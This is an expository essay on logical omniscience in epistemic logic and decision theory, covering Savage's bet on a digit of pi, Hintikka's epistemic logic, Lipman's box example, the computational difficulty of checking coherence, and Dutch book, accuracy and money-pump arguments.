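# Logical omniscience and the inconsistency of real beliefs and preferences

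## What is logical omniscience, and who first saw it as a problem?

Logical omniscience is the property of knowing, or being certain of, every logical and mathematical consequence of what one knows. A logically omniscient person who knew the axioms of arithmetic would know every theorem that follows from them, including those no one has yet proved. No real person is logically omniscient, but the standard theories of knowledge, rational belief and rational choice describe an agent who is. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued since the 1960s about what to make of this mismatch.

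The American statistician Leonard Savage gave a much-cited example in 1967. Suppose a person can bet on a remote digit of π. The definition of π determines the digit, so anyone who knows the definition could in principle compute it. To comply with Savage's own theory of rational choice, the person would have to do so before betting, even if the computation cost more than the prize, which Savage thought wasteful. He asked whether one could improve the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether that would "entail paradox". The philosopher Ian Hacking took this question as his starting point in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1988), which first appeared in 1967.

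### The vocabulary of rational choice

To see why the theory has this result, one needs a few of its terms. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, the second edition of a book of 1954, introduced several of them with an omelet. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, which may be rotten, lying beside it. The cook has three options:

| Option | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
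|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

- A state is a complete description of one way the world might be, so far as it matters to the problem. "The egg is rotten" is a state.
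- A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, such as getting a six-egg omelet.
- An act is an option, represented as a function from states to consequences. Each row of the table is an act.
- A preference is a ranking of one act over another. The cook may prefer the saucer to the bowl.
- A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The cook's credence that the egg is rotten might be 0.1.
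- A probability is a number that obeys certain axioms. If the cook's credences are probabilities, a credence of 0.1 in "rotten" goes with 0.9 in "good".
- A utility is a number for how much the person values a consequence, say 10 for the six-egg omelet and 0 for no omelet at all.

The rational cook picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its consequences, weighted by the probabilities of the states. Suppose a six-egg omelet is worth 10, or 9 if there is a saucer to wash, a five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash is worth 7, and no omelet is worth 0. With a credence of 0.1 that the egg is rotten, the bowl scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and the saucer scores 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8. If the credence rises to 0.2, the bowl scores 8 and the saucer 8.6, so the saucer is better. Economists were already working with agents of this kind after John von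 Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on game theory in the 1940s. In *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, Zappia credits Savage with making a compelling case that people should behave as though their beliefs were personal probabilities.

A state has to describe everything relevant. If it also has to be consistent, then the digit of π, unlike the condition of the egg, is the same in every state. The claim that the remote digit is a 7 is therefore true in all of the states or in none, so its probability is 1 or 0. Most people without a computer would give each of the ten possible digits a credence of 0.1, but an agent who satisfies the theory can't do so.

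Savage handled some kinds of ignorance by dividing states more finely. If a cook did not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet, Savage split the two states, a good egg and a rotten one, into four, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to the cook's question. This fails with π, because in the extra states π would have a digit that it cannot have. (Some later theorists accept such states and call them impossible worlds.) As early as 1954, Savage included the decimal expansion of π in a list of things a person might be uncertain about, which ranged from a single egg to the whole history of the universe. He called the π example "a little anomalous", because the person could find out anything he did not know about π by thinking hard enough.

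### Hacking's three cases

Hacking saw that the difficulty extends beyond the example of π. Savage's theory implies that if some evidence entails a hypothesis, a person should be at least as confident of the hypothesis as of the evidence. Hacking distinguished three reasons why a person may be unable to meet this requirement.

In the case of the remote digit of π, the person knows an algorithm, a procedure that is sure to reach the answer in a finite number of steps, but running it takes too much work. In other cases the person knows no algorithm for finding out whether the hypothesis follows. Hacking divided these into cases where nobody knows one and cases where somebody does but the person who has to decide has no access to it. Sometimes no algorithm exists. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every pair of sentences in first-order logic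 (the ordinary logic of "all" and "some"), whether one follows from the other.

These differences matter for Savage's question. A theory that accounts for the effort of thinking might handle the bet on π, since the bettor could weigh the effort of the computation against the prize. It is much less clear how much effort the theory should assume when nobody knows a method, and if no general method exists, it cannot assign an effort to using one.

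However, an algorithm answers a whole family of questions, while people are often ignorant of the answer to just one. The logician Rohit Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, illustrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, the long-unproved claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, some sound formal system has it as an axiom, and its proof in that system is very short. If it is false, a single even number refutes it. Either way, a short demonstration exists, and people remain ignorant because they do not know which one it is. Parikh concludes that measures of computational difficulty miss what is puzzling about ignorance of a single mathematical fact. His argument does not refute Hacking's classification, but it suggests that computational difficulty is only part of the problem.

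Savage's hope for a more realistic theory has not been fulfilled. Standard Bayesianism holds that rational credences are probabilities, which a person revises in light of evidence. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes that it still assumes everything is instantly accessible to the agent, and he thinks it "not obvious" that anyone can build a model without that assumption.

### The same assumption in the logic of knowledge

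Logicians reached the problem without considering bets. Parikh traces it back to Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates asks a slave boy for the side of a square with twice the area of a square of side two. The boy guesses four, which gives an area of sixteen instead of eight, and then three, which gives nine. Under further questioning, he agrees that the side he needs is the diagonal of the original square. Socrates infers that the boy had the answer in him from the start. Parikh notes a tension in this: if the boy already had the knowledge, he did not need the deduction, yet Socrates brought him to the answer by leading him through one.

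The modern version came with epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* dates the field from G.H. von Wright's work in 1951 and names Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) as its foundational text. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (Jago, 2006) explains that Hintikka treated knowledge as the ruling out of possibilities. Someone in a windowless room may consider it possible that it is raining and possible that it is not. When they see the rain, they rule out the second possibility. On this account, knowing something means that it is true in every state one still considers possible.

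Logical omniscience follows from the definition of knowledge. Suppose that Ann knows p, and that q follows from p. By the definition, p is true in every state that Ann considers possible. Each of those states is consistent and complete, so q must also be true in it, since a state with p true and q false would contain a contradiction. By the same definition, Ann therefore knows q. The argument holds regardless of how long the proof from p to q is, or of Ann's memory, training or available time. She also knows every logical truth, because a logical truth holds in all states. She cannot believe a contradiction, because no contradiction is true in any state.

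Jago lists seven conditions that go under the name of logical omniscience. The strongest is the one just derived, and it implies all the others. Some of the weaker ones look harmless, such as the condition that anyone who knows "p and q" also knows p and knows q. Others are still demanding, such as the condition that anyone who knows a sentence knows every sentence logically equivalent to it, however differently worded. Decision theorists call the corresponding condition in their field respect for logical equivalence, which means responding in the same way to two logically equivalent descriptions.

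Hintikka saw the difficulty himself in 1962, though he did not yet call it logical omniscience. He kept the logic but changed his account of what it describes. If we could show a man, by an argument he would accept, that q follows from what he says he knows, it would be irrational for him to keep saying he does not know whether q is true. Hintikka called such a position "indefensible", and he read his rules as identifying which positions are open to this kind of criticism.

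Jago argues that the reply fails, and his case is hard to answer. Hintikka's logic leaves out some things that almost everyone accepts with little or no argument, such as that nothing can be red all over and green all over at once. It also includes consequences that involve sentences too long for any human being to parse, and nobody would accept an argument they cannot read. Replacing "an argument the person would accept" with "a proof" makes the definition match the logic exactly, but the definition then only restates that q follows from p, and no longer explains why a person who knows p should count as knowing q. Max Hocutt had made a similar complaint, that epistemic logic, so understood, is "merely logic applied to the propositional contents of what happen to be knowledge claims".

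By 1975 Hintikka had come to present the matter as a clash between four claims, which cannot all be true:

1. A person knows something exactly when it is true in every world that the person considers possible.
2. Some people know a thing without knowing everything that follows from it.
3. A sentence is a logical truth exactly when it is true in every logically possible world.
4. Every world that a person considers possible is logically possible.

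Jago argues that people can miss a consequence of what they know, since mathematicians surely learned something from the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He is answering a possible objection that a valid conclusion is already contained in its premises and so cannot be news. Hintikka also accepted that people miss consequences, and he gave up the claim that whatever a person considers possible is logically possible. People who cannot follow every consequence, he wrote, have to reckon with "options which only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions".

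### Three idealizations

The ideal agent in these theories sees every logical consequence of what it knows, has consistent beliefs and preferences, and has a probability and a utility for every case that could arise. Writers often treat these three traits as one, but a person can fall short in one of them and not in the others.

The first case is a careful bettor who has not computed the digit of π. She gives each of the ten digits a credence of 0.1, so her credences add up to 1. No two of her beliefs contradict each other, and she has thought about every outcome of the bet and knows what each is worth to her. Her only failing is that she has not seen what follows from the definition of π. Parikh would call her an incomplete reasoner, meaning someone who fails to endorse a consequence of what she endorses. However, the axioms of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, and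 theorists who treat mathematical truths in the same way must count her credences as incoherent too. Even so, she needs to do a calculation, and until she has done it, she has no reason to favor one digit over another.

Inconsistency is a different failing. Parikh imagines a woman, Carol, with a credence of 0.3 in one event, 0.3 in another, and 0.8 in the claim that at least one of them will happen. The last credence should be at most 0.6, the sum of the other two. Even if Carol sees every logical relation between these claims and has a credence for each, her credences are still inconsistent, and an opponent can exploit them. He stakes $3 on the first event, $3 on the second and $2 on neither happening, at Carol's odds. If exactly one event happens, he wins $7 and loses $5. If neither happens, he wins $8 and loses $6. If both happen, he gains even more, so Carol loses at least $2 whatever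 the outcome.

The example works because credences come in degrees. Inconsistency is harder to combine with logical omniscience when beliefs are outright. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a person who held contradictory beliefs and drew every consequence would believe everything. Parikh considers it fortunate that people do not do this. Someone may believe that all men are equal, that Gandhi and Hitler were men, and that the two were not equal, without agreeing that pigs fly.

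A farmer in 1850 could have the remaining failing even if she reasoned perfectly and her beliefs and preferences were consistent. Suppose she is asked whether surgeons should give her heart to a stranger after her death. She has never conceived of a transplant, so she has no credence about how one would turn out and no utility for the result. Her existing preferences may not settle the question, however well she reasons from them.

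Savage admitted that it is unrealistic to suppose a person has foreseen every case. He named this demand after the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to its extreme, it would require a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of his life, in every detail and under every possible state of the world, and choose one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and added that nobody could plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. The rules of chess determine every position that can arise, so a player who saw all their consequences could plan a whole game. Real players can't, because the reasoning is too hard for them. A picnic can also go wrong in ways that nobody thought of.

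Savage's remedy was to apply the theory only to what he called small worlds, in which a person chooses to consider only a few states and acts. He admitted that he could not say how to choose these worlds. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that modern Bayesians have forgotten the restriction and treat the theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances. But even following the restriction strictly does not solve the problem of the bet on π. That bet is already a small world, with one digit, ten possible answers and a known prize, and the theory still requires the bettor to know the digit.

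## What does the assumption require of probabilities and utilities?

A bettor who follows Savage's theory has to know the remote digit of π because the theory combines the axioms of probability with the rule that every state is consistent. That rule also constrains preferences, since an act is a function from states to consequences.

### The axioms of probability

More than one formal system goes by the name of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes the axioms of the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov as the orthodox ones, and philosophers usually have these in mind. With P(A) for the probability of a statement A, they come to this:

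1. P(A) is never below 0.
2. If A is true in every state, then P(A) = 1.
3. If no state makes both A and B true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

(Kolmogorov also applied the third axiom to infinite lists of statements, which makes no difference here.) Three consequences follow in a few lines each.

Every logical truth has probability 1 by the second axiom, because it holds in every state. This requirement seems harmless for "the egg is rotten or it is not", but it also applies to a theorem whose shortest proof fills a thousand pages. A contradiction has probability 0, because its denial is a logical truth and the two probabilities must add to 1.

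If A and B are equivalent, meaning true in exactly the same states, they must have equal probability. Because they are equivalent, "A" and "not B" are never true together, and one of them is true in every state, so P(A) + P(not B) = 1. Since P(B) + P(not B) = 1 as well, P(A) = P(B). Schwarz mentions a rule of school arithmetic that shows how demanding this is. A whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A child who has not learned the rule may see that the digits of 471 add up to 12, a multiple of 3, and still be unsure whether 471 is divisible by 3.

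No statement is more probable than what it implies. If A implies B, then B is true in every state where A is true, and perhaps in some others. By the third axiom, P(B) equals P(A) plus the probability of "B without A", which is at least 0 by the first axiom. A physicist who is 90 percent sure of a theory and 50 percent sure of a prediction violates this rule if the theory implies the prediction, even if nobody has carried out the derivation. She could correct the mistake by becoming surer of the prediction or less sure of the theory, and the axioms do not determine which she should do.

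To apply the second and third axioms, a person needs to know which statements are true in every state and which pairs of statements exclude each other. The arithmetic is easy, but learning this is hard and may take any amount of logic and mathematics.

### The sixth decimal of π

In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) examine Savage's problem with a much less remote digit, the sixth decimal of π. They treat the digit as a quantity that could in principle vary from state to state, as the temperature in Chicago does. But π begins 3.141592, so the digit is 2 in every state. The value 2 therefore has probability 1 and each of the other nine has probability 0. As with Savage's remote digit, no value can have an intermediate probability.

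Someone who considers all ten digits equally likely has an expected value of 4.5 for the digit, so she would pay $4.50 for a ticket that pays the digit in dollars. The ticket pays $2 in every state, so she would always lose $2.50. If she must be equally willing to sell the ticket at her price, any price below $2 also guarantees a loss. Seidenfeld and colleagues count every price other than $2 as incoherent.

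Not knowing this digit can also spoil a bet on something other than mathematics. In another of their examples, a statistician considers a circle and a square whose corners lie on it. Someone picks a point inside the circle at random, with equal chances for regions of equal area. The chance that the point lands in the square is the square's area divided by the circle's. If the circle has radius r, its area is πr². The square's diagonal is 2r, so by Pythagoras's theorem the square's area is 2r². The chance is therefore 2r²/(πr²), or 2/π.

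The statistician understands this derivation but knows only the first five decimals of π, 3.14159, so she can work out only that 2/π is between about 0.6366183 and 0.6366203. Suppose someone offers her, for 63.662 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the point lands in the square. The price falls inside that range, so she can't tell whether the bet is favorable, fair or unfavorable. The ticket is worth slightly less than its price because the sixth decimal of π is 2, but it would be worth slightly more if that digit were 0.

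The difference is only about 23 cents on a prize of a million dollars. But the point lands in the square in some states and not in others, so the bet is on an ordinary uncertain event. The statistician still does not know her own probability for that event, even though what she knows about the circle and the square determines it exactly.

### Savage's axioms for preference

Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences among acts. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, a guide to his axioms for statisticians, explain what this added to earlier work. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had derived probabilities from a person's bets, taking the value of money for granted, and von Neumann and Morgenstern had derived utilities from a person's choices, taking the probabilities for granted. If a person's preferences satisfy Savage's seven axioms, the person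 chooses as though maximizing expected utility, for some set of probabilities and some set of utilities. For Savage, preferring one act to another meant, roughly, that the person would choose it if those were the only two available. He thought it important that preferences be revealed by decisions, not by answers to introspective questions.

His first axiom combines two requirements, and the second expresses a third:

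- Completeness: for any two acts, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a cook who likes the saucer at least as much as the bowl, and the bowl at least as much as throwing the egg away, likes the saucer at least as much as throwing the egg away.
- The sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same consequence in some states, it makes no difference to the person's preference between them what that consequence is.

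Savage illustrated the sure-thing principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Republican was going to win, and he would buy if he knew that the Democrat was, so he decides to buy without waiting for the result. Pawitan and Lee object that this example involves only two acts, while the axiom compares four. They use a race between three horses instead:

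| Bet | Horse A wins | Horse B wins | Horse C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On A and C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On B and C | $0 | $100 | $100 |

If horse C wins, the bet on A and the bet on B both pay nothing, and the two double bets both pay $100. The possibility that C wins is therefore no reason to prefer one bet to the other in either pair. Someone who prefers the bet on A to the bet on B must also prefer the double bet on A and C to the double bet on B and C. For credences, this amounts to part of the third axiom of probability: if A is more likely than B, then "A or C" is more likely than "B or C".

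Transitivity and the sure-thing principle require preferences to be consistent, while completeness requires a person to have a preference for every pair of acts. None of these conditions refers to logic, but the definition of an act already assumes logical omniscience. Savage saw no point in distinguishing two acts that had the same consequences in every state, so he identified an act with its consequences.

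### Lipman's box

Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, gives an example of what this identification leads to. A person can have either $100 or a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and contains $200 otherwise, and this rule is written on a blackboard. Lipman supposes that the digit is not 1, so the box contains $200.

The digit is the same in every consistent state, so the box pays $200 in every state. By Savage's criterion, choosing the box is the same act as accepting a gift of $200. A rational person would therefore choose the box over $100, or even $190. Most people would see the box as a gamble with a nine in ten chance of winning $200, which is worth $180 on average, so taking $190 in cash instead would be sensible. But under the theory, that choice can only mean preferring $190 to $200.

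Lipman also proves a general result about how people respond to information. He calls two pieces of information logically equivalent if they are true in the same states. Expected utility implies respect for logical equivalence, meaning that equivalent pieces of information always lead to the same ranking of acts. Someone who maximizes expected utility responds to information by ruling out the states in which it is false. She then averages each act's utilities over the remaining states, weighting them by probabilities scaled up to total 1. Equivalent pieces of information leave the same states, so they produce the same averages and the same ranking.

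The rule about divisibility by 3 illustrates what the result excludes. An organizer draws a number from 10 to 99. Ben, who values money in proportion to its amount, can have either $5 or a ticket that pays $30 if the number is divisible by 9. Ten of the 90 numbers are, so the ticket is worth about $3.33 and Ben chooses the $5. If the organizer tells him that the number is divisible by 3, only 30 numbers remain. The ticket is now worth $10, and Ben switches to it. If the organizer instead tells him that the digits add up to a multiple of 3, and Ben does not know the rule, he may think this is irrelevant to his ticket and keep the $5. No assignment of probabilities and utilities to consistent states yields both choices, because the two messages leave the same 30 numbers.

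Lipman calls this kind of reversal a framing effect and concludes that framing effects are inconsistent with expected utility. He considers only people who fail to see that two messages are equivalent. Some writers also use the term when people see the equivalence and respond differently anyway. Expected utility theory excludes both kinds of response, but only the first involves a lack of logical omniscience.

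Lipman traces the problem to the practice of representing a piece of information by the states in which it is true, not to averaging utilities or to the rule for updating probabilities. His own model adds impossible worlds so that two equivalent messages can correspond to different sets of states.

### How many acts must a person rank?

Completeness requires a great deal even when the facts are simple. Suppose ten eggs lie on a table and each is either good or rotten, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Suppose also that there are only two prizes, a dollar and nothing. An act assigns one of the two prizes to each state, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ acts, a number with 309 digits. Completeness requires a preference or indifference between the acts in each of about 10⁶¹⁶ pairs. Some acts are easy to describe, such as a bet that exactly three eggs are rotten, but nearly all have no description much shorter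 than a full list of the states in which they pay.

A person who already has coherent credences has less work to do than this number suggests. With two prizes, the better act is the one more likely to yield the better prize, so the probabilities of the 1,024 states determine the whole ranking of acts. If the person thinks the condition of one egg has no bearing on the others, ten probabilities are enough. But Savage could not use this shortcut, because he derived probabilities from preferences that were already complete.

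Many of the acts are also impossible to perform. Lipman notes that in the standard framework, a person has preferences over every function from states to consequences. The cook with the doubtful sixth egg therefore has to rank an act that produces a six-egg omelet even if the egg is rotten.

Savage realized that a person may feel undecided between two acts without being indifferent. He conjectured that a theory in which some pairs of acts are incomparable would prove "a blind alley", much less powerful and hardly more realistic, but he added that only an enthusiastic exploration could tell us much about the question.

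Adding inconsistent states to allow for mathematical ignorance makes the demand even larger. Lipman imagines a person who can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of √2 and thinks each could be anything from 0 to 9. He counts at least 100,000 states where there is really only one. (If every state had to specify all the digits at once, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.) An act, which would be a single amount of money if there were only one state, becomes a list of 100,000 amounts. Lipman finds it odd to model people with limited powers of reasoning by making them compare so many more options.

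### The difficulty of checking coherence

Savage accepted that his theory described people's behavior only crudely. He intended it mainly as a standard "to police my own decisions for consistency". He compared it to logic, which people can use to detect inconsistencies in their beliefs "with sufficient trouble". Computer science gives some idea of how difficult it is to detect them.

If a woman is certain of each of 50 statements, all built from simpler statements with "and", "or" and "not", her credences are coherent exactly when some state makes all 50 true. She can give such a state probability 1, and without one no assignment of probabilities gives 1 to every statement. Computer scientists call deciding whether such a state exists the satisfiability problem, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving it. With 30 simple statements there are more than a billion combinations of true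 and false, and each further simple statement doubles the number. A general method for checking coherence would have to handle this case, so checking coherence is at least as hard.

It is often much easier to confirm that a given assignment of probabilities fits a person's credences, and so that the credences are coherent, than to find such an assignment or show that none exists. If a person's credences in n statements are coherent, some assignment fits them all and gives positive probability to at most n + 1 states. For 50 credences that means at most 51 states, and a computer could check the sums quickly.

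Coherence is harder to check for statements that contain "all" and "some", which first-order logic covers. A credence of 0.5 in a sentence is coherent only if the sentence is neither a logical truth nor a contradiction. Church and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide whether this condition holds for every first-order sentence.

Even a person with coherent credences faces heavy computation when she learns something new. *Humility and Complexity* (Greco 2025) discusses the philosopher Gilbert Harman's 1986 argument that extensive use of probabilities is too complicated for finite beings. Harman thought the work of revising credences would grow explosively with the number of beliefs. A few years later, the computer scientist George Cooper proved that exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as satisfiability and many related problems.

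These results concern the hardest cases, and a person can easily check many ordinary sets of credences. Checking Carol's credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, for example, takes one addition. But the results count against the idea that a person could keep all her beliefs coherent by applying a routine procedure.

### Small worlds

Savage's restriction to small worlds makes the numbers more manageable. He explained how a small world relates to a larger one using a dozen eggs, one of them brown. Someone who cares only about the brown egg can work with two states. "The brown egg is rotten" describes this small world completely. In the world of all twelve eggs, it covers 2¹¹ = 2,048 states, one for each possible condition of the other eleven. The small world therefore includes every state of the larger one but ignores some of the differences between them. With two prizes, there are four acts to rank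 in the small world and 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ in the large one.

Savage thought that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle, but another of his examples suggests that using one that is too small can. A person going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. If owning the bathing suit counts as a consequence, its value depends on whether the picnic is near water. Savage's third axiom rules this out, since it requires a person to rank consequences in the same way whatever the state. He replied that owning the suit is not really a consequence, and that the consequences are such things as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while they swim. The person therefore has to describe the situation more finely until nothing she has left out affects how much she values a consequence, and each refinement makes the small world larger.

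Planning ahead adds to the list of acts. Savage treated a series of decisions as a single choice of a policy, so breaking the egg into the bowl becomes several acts, each with a different plan in case of disaster. One plan is to have toast, and another is to take the family to a restaurant.

Binmore offers a different explanation of why the world has to be small. On his reading of Savage, people begin with snap judgments, consider what they would believe if they received various pieces of information, and revise their judgments until they are consistent. This works only if they can consider every piece of information they might receive. Binmore thinks that is impossible in science, where nobody can guess what possibilities future theories will introduce. He takes Savage's phrase "utterly ridiculous" to refer to using the theory where such revision is impossible. That goes beyond the passage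 he cites, which is about planning a whole life in advance. But his explanation does show that a small world spares people from having to foresee every case, as well as from some calculation.

Greco also recommends small worlds, as an answer to Harman. He proposes that a person facing a decision builds a small model of the situation and then reasons with probabilities inside it. This conflicts with regularity, the principle that no coherent hypothesis should be given a probability of 0. Under regularity, a person would have to leave some probability for every coherent hypothesis, including that she is a brain in a vat, so her model could never be small. Greco concludes that regularity is suitable at most for logically omniscient agents.

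His proposal leaves most of the difficulty in the first stage, where the person decides what to include. Greco illustrates it with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery. It knows that the bomb is on the same wagon but does not infer that the bomb will come out too. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans, but the bomb explodes just after it deduces that moving the wagon will not change the color of the walls. A third robot sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant, but is still listing the irrelevant ones when the bomb explodes. All three robots have only yes-or-no beliefs, so Greco argues that the problem of choosing what to consider would remain even if people gave up probabilities.

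## Why would anyone require it of a rational person?

Philosophers who defend the axioms of probability usually argue that anyone who violates them is worse off than she needs to be, however the world turns out. Of the two best-known arguments of this kind, one measures the harm in money and the other in distance from the truth.

### A guaranteed loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to a person, that together guarantee her a loss. Ramsey and de Finetti used the idea to argue that credences should be coherent. Their argument needs a link between credences and prices. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) illustrates this link with a bet on the weather. Someone who is 70 percent confident of rain should pay any amount below $7 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, and should sell such a ticket for any amount above $7.

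Suppose Dora has a credence of 0.2 that her train will be late, and 0.3 that it will be late and it will snow. She pays a bookmaker 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the train is late and it snows. He pays her 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the train is late. These trades leave her 10 cents down before anything happens.

| What happens | Dora collects | Dora pays out | Her total, with the prices |
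|---|---|---|---|
| Late, with snow | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| Late, no snow | $0 | $1 | −$1.10 |
| On time | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |

At these prices Dora is indifferent to each bet. If the bookmaker improves each price by a cent for her, she wants to trade and still loses at least 8 cents. De Finetti proved that a bookmaker can construct such a set of bets against a person if, and only if, that person's credences are incoherent.

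The obvious objection is that Dora can refuse to bet. Even if she would accept each bet by itself, she may see that the pair is a bad deal and turn it down. Defenders of the argument usually reply that the loss is only a symptom of a mistake in how she values the tickets, which she makes even if nobody ever bets with her. The ticket she sold pays whenever the one she bought does, and sometimes when that one doesn't, yet she values it less.

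### Distance from the truth

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce offered an argument that does not involve betting. He treated a credence as more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a popular measure, the Brier score, which squares each credence's distance from the truth and adds the results. If the train is late and it snows, Dora's distances are 0.8 and 0.7, so her penalty is 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13.

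Now compare her with someone who gives both claims a credence of 0.25, which is coherent:

| What happens | Dora's penalty (0.2 and 0.3) | Penalty for 0.25 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Late, with snow | 1.13 | 1.125 |
| Late, no snow | 0.73 | 0.625 |
| On time | 0.13 | 0.125 |

The coherent credences are more accurate in every state, so Dora could know they were better without knowing anything about the train. In general, for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are closer to the truth in every state, and no credences improve on coherent ones in this way. This theorem holds for the Brier score and for every other continuous measure of accuracy under which a person with coherent credences expects her own to score best.

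One objection is that the credences with better scores may fit the evidence worse. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine someone who knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. Her credence in heads is 0.7, as it should be, but her credence in tails is 0.6. Every pair of credences that gets a better Brier score than hers however the coin lands includes a credence in heads other than 0.7. The sensible correction is to keep 0.7 for heads and lower her credence in tails to 0.3, but that makes her less accurate if the coin lands tails. The argument therefore shows that something is wrong with her credences, but not how to repair them. Psychologists have separately measured whether coherent people are in fact more accurate.

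### Trading in circles

The corresponding argument about preferences is the money pump. Suppose Eric would rather visit Rome than Paris, Paris than Oslo, and Oslo than Rome. He has a ticket to Rome. A trader offers to exchange it for a ticket to Oslo, then the Oslo ticket for one to Paris, then the Paris ticket for one to Rome, charging a dollar each time. If Eric's preferences are strong enough, he accepts every offer and ends up with the ticket he started with and three dollars less.

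Eric might foresee this and refuse the first swap. Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published a version in 2020 that works against someone who looks ahead. Suppose Eric has no ticket yet, and the trader tells him the whole plan in advance. Eric can buy the Rome ticket now for a dollar. If he declines, he can have the Paris ticket free, and if he declines that too, he can choose freely between Rome and Oslo.

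Eric reasons backward. At the last stage he would choose Oslo over Rome, so at the second stage he is really choosing between Paris and Oslo, and he would take Paris. His first choice is therefore between Rome for a dollar and Paris for nothing, and he pays the dollar. He could have had Rome for free by declining twice and then choosing it.

This is a good argument against preferences that run in a circle. It doesn't support completeness, because Eric already has a preference between every pair of cities, and his trouble is that those preferences conflict.

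### Must a rational person have a preference for every pair?

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the mathematician Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. He thought other axioms also described people inaccurately, but he found this one hard to accept even as a norm. Some choices are so hypothetical that a person will never face them, and others are too complex for her to have any feeling about. Aumann saw nothing irrational in declining to rank the options in such cases. He also showed that if a person's preferences satisfy the other axioms, one can still assign utilities so that the option she prefers always has the higher number. But a higher number no longer implies that she has a preference.

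If preferring something just means choosing it, completeness is trivial, since a person who has to choose will choose something. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a reason for separating preference from choice. Many people have no clear preference between losing their hearing and losing their ability to walk. If they were exactly indifferent, adding £10 to the loss of hearing would make them prefer that option, but for most people it wouldn't.

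Such a person may be open to exploitation. Suppose Fay has no preference between a job in law and a job in music, and would still have none if the law job came with a $100 bonus. She starts with the law job and the bonus, swaps them for the music job, and later swaps that for the law job without the bonus. Neither swap went against her preferences, but she has lost $100.

Fay's case is weaker than Eric's because her preferences permitted the swaps without requiring them. She could have avoided the loss with a simple policy of never accepting anything worse than an option she had already given up.

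The textbook gives a similar example with bets. A person's credence in some claim is a range from 0.2 to 0.8 rather than a single number. One bet wins her £1.40 if the claim is true and loses her £1 if it is false. A second bet wins her £1.40 if the claim is false and loses her £1 if it is true. Each is attractive at one end of her range and unattractive at the other, so on a permissive view she may refuse both, even though accepting both would guarantee her 40 pence. Someone with a precise credence never refuses both, because the first is favorable at any credence above about 0.42 and the second at any credence below about 0.58.

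In 2010, the philosopher Adam Elga used a pair of bets like this to argue that rational credences must be precise. He considered the reply that a person who has refused the first bet must accept the second, but objected that her choice would then depend on a bet no longer on offer. Someone with the same credences who had never seen the first bet could refuse the second.

This objection doesn't seem decisive. Plans and promises also make it reasonable for two people with the same options to choose differently because of their pasts. The examples do support a weaker norm, which the textbook calls completability. It requires that the gaps in a person's preferences can be filled without violating the other axioms. Fay can satisfy that norm without having any preference between law and music.

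### Do the arguments reach logical omniscience?

Dora's mistake was easy to see, but the axioms also prohibit mistakes that nobody can see. Suppose a mathematician has a credence of 0.9 in Goldbach's conjecture, so she will buy or sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the conjecture is true. One of these trades is a Dutch book, but nobody knows which. If the conjecture is true, it is true in every consistent state, so a bookmaker who buys the ticket from her is certain to gain 10 cents. If it is false, a bookmaker who sells her the ticket is certain to gain 90 cents.

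Hacking replied that a bet pays only if someone finds out the answer. A bookmaker who is as ignorant as the mathematician cannot pick the winning side, so he can't exploit her uncertainty. A bookmaker who already has a proof can, just as one who already knows who won a horse race can profit from anyone who doesn't, but losing bets to someone better informed doesn't show that a person is irrational.

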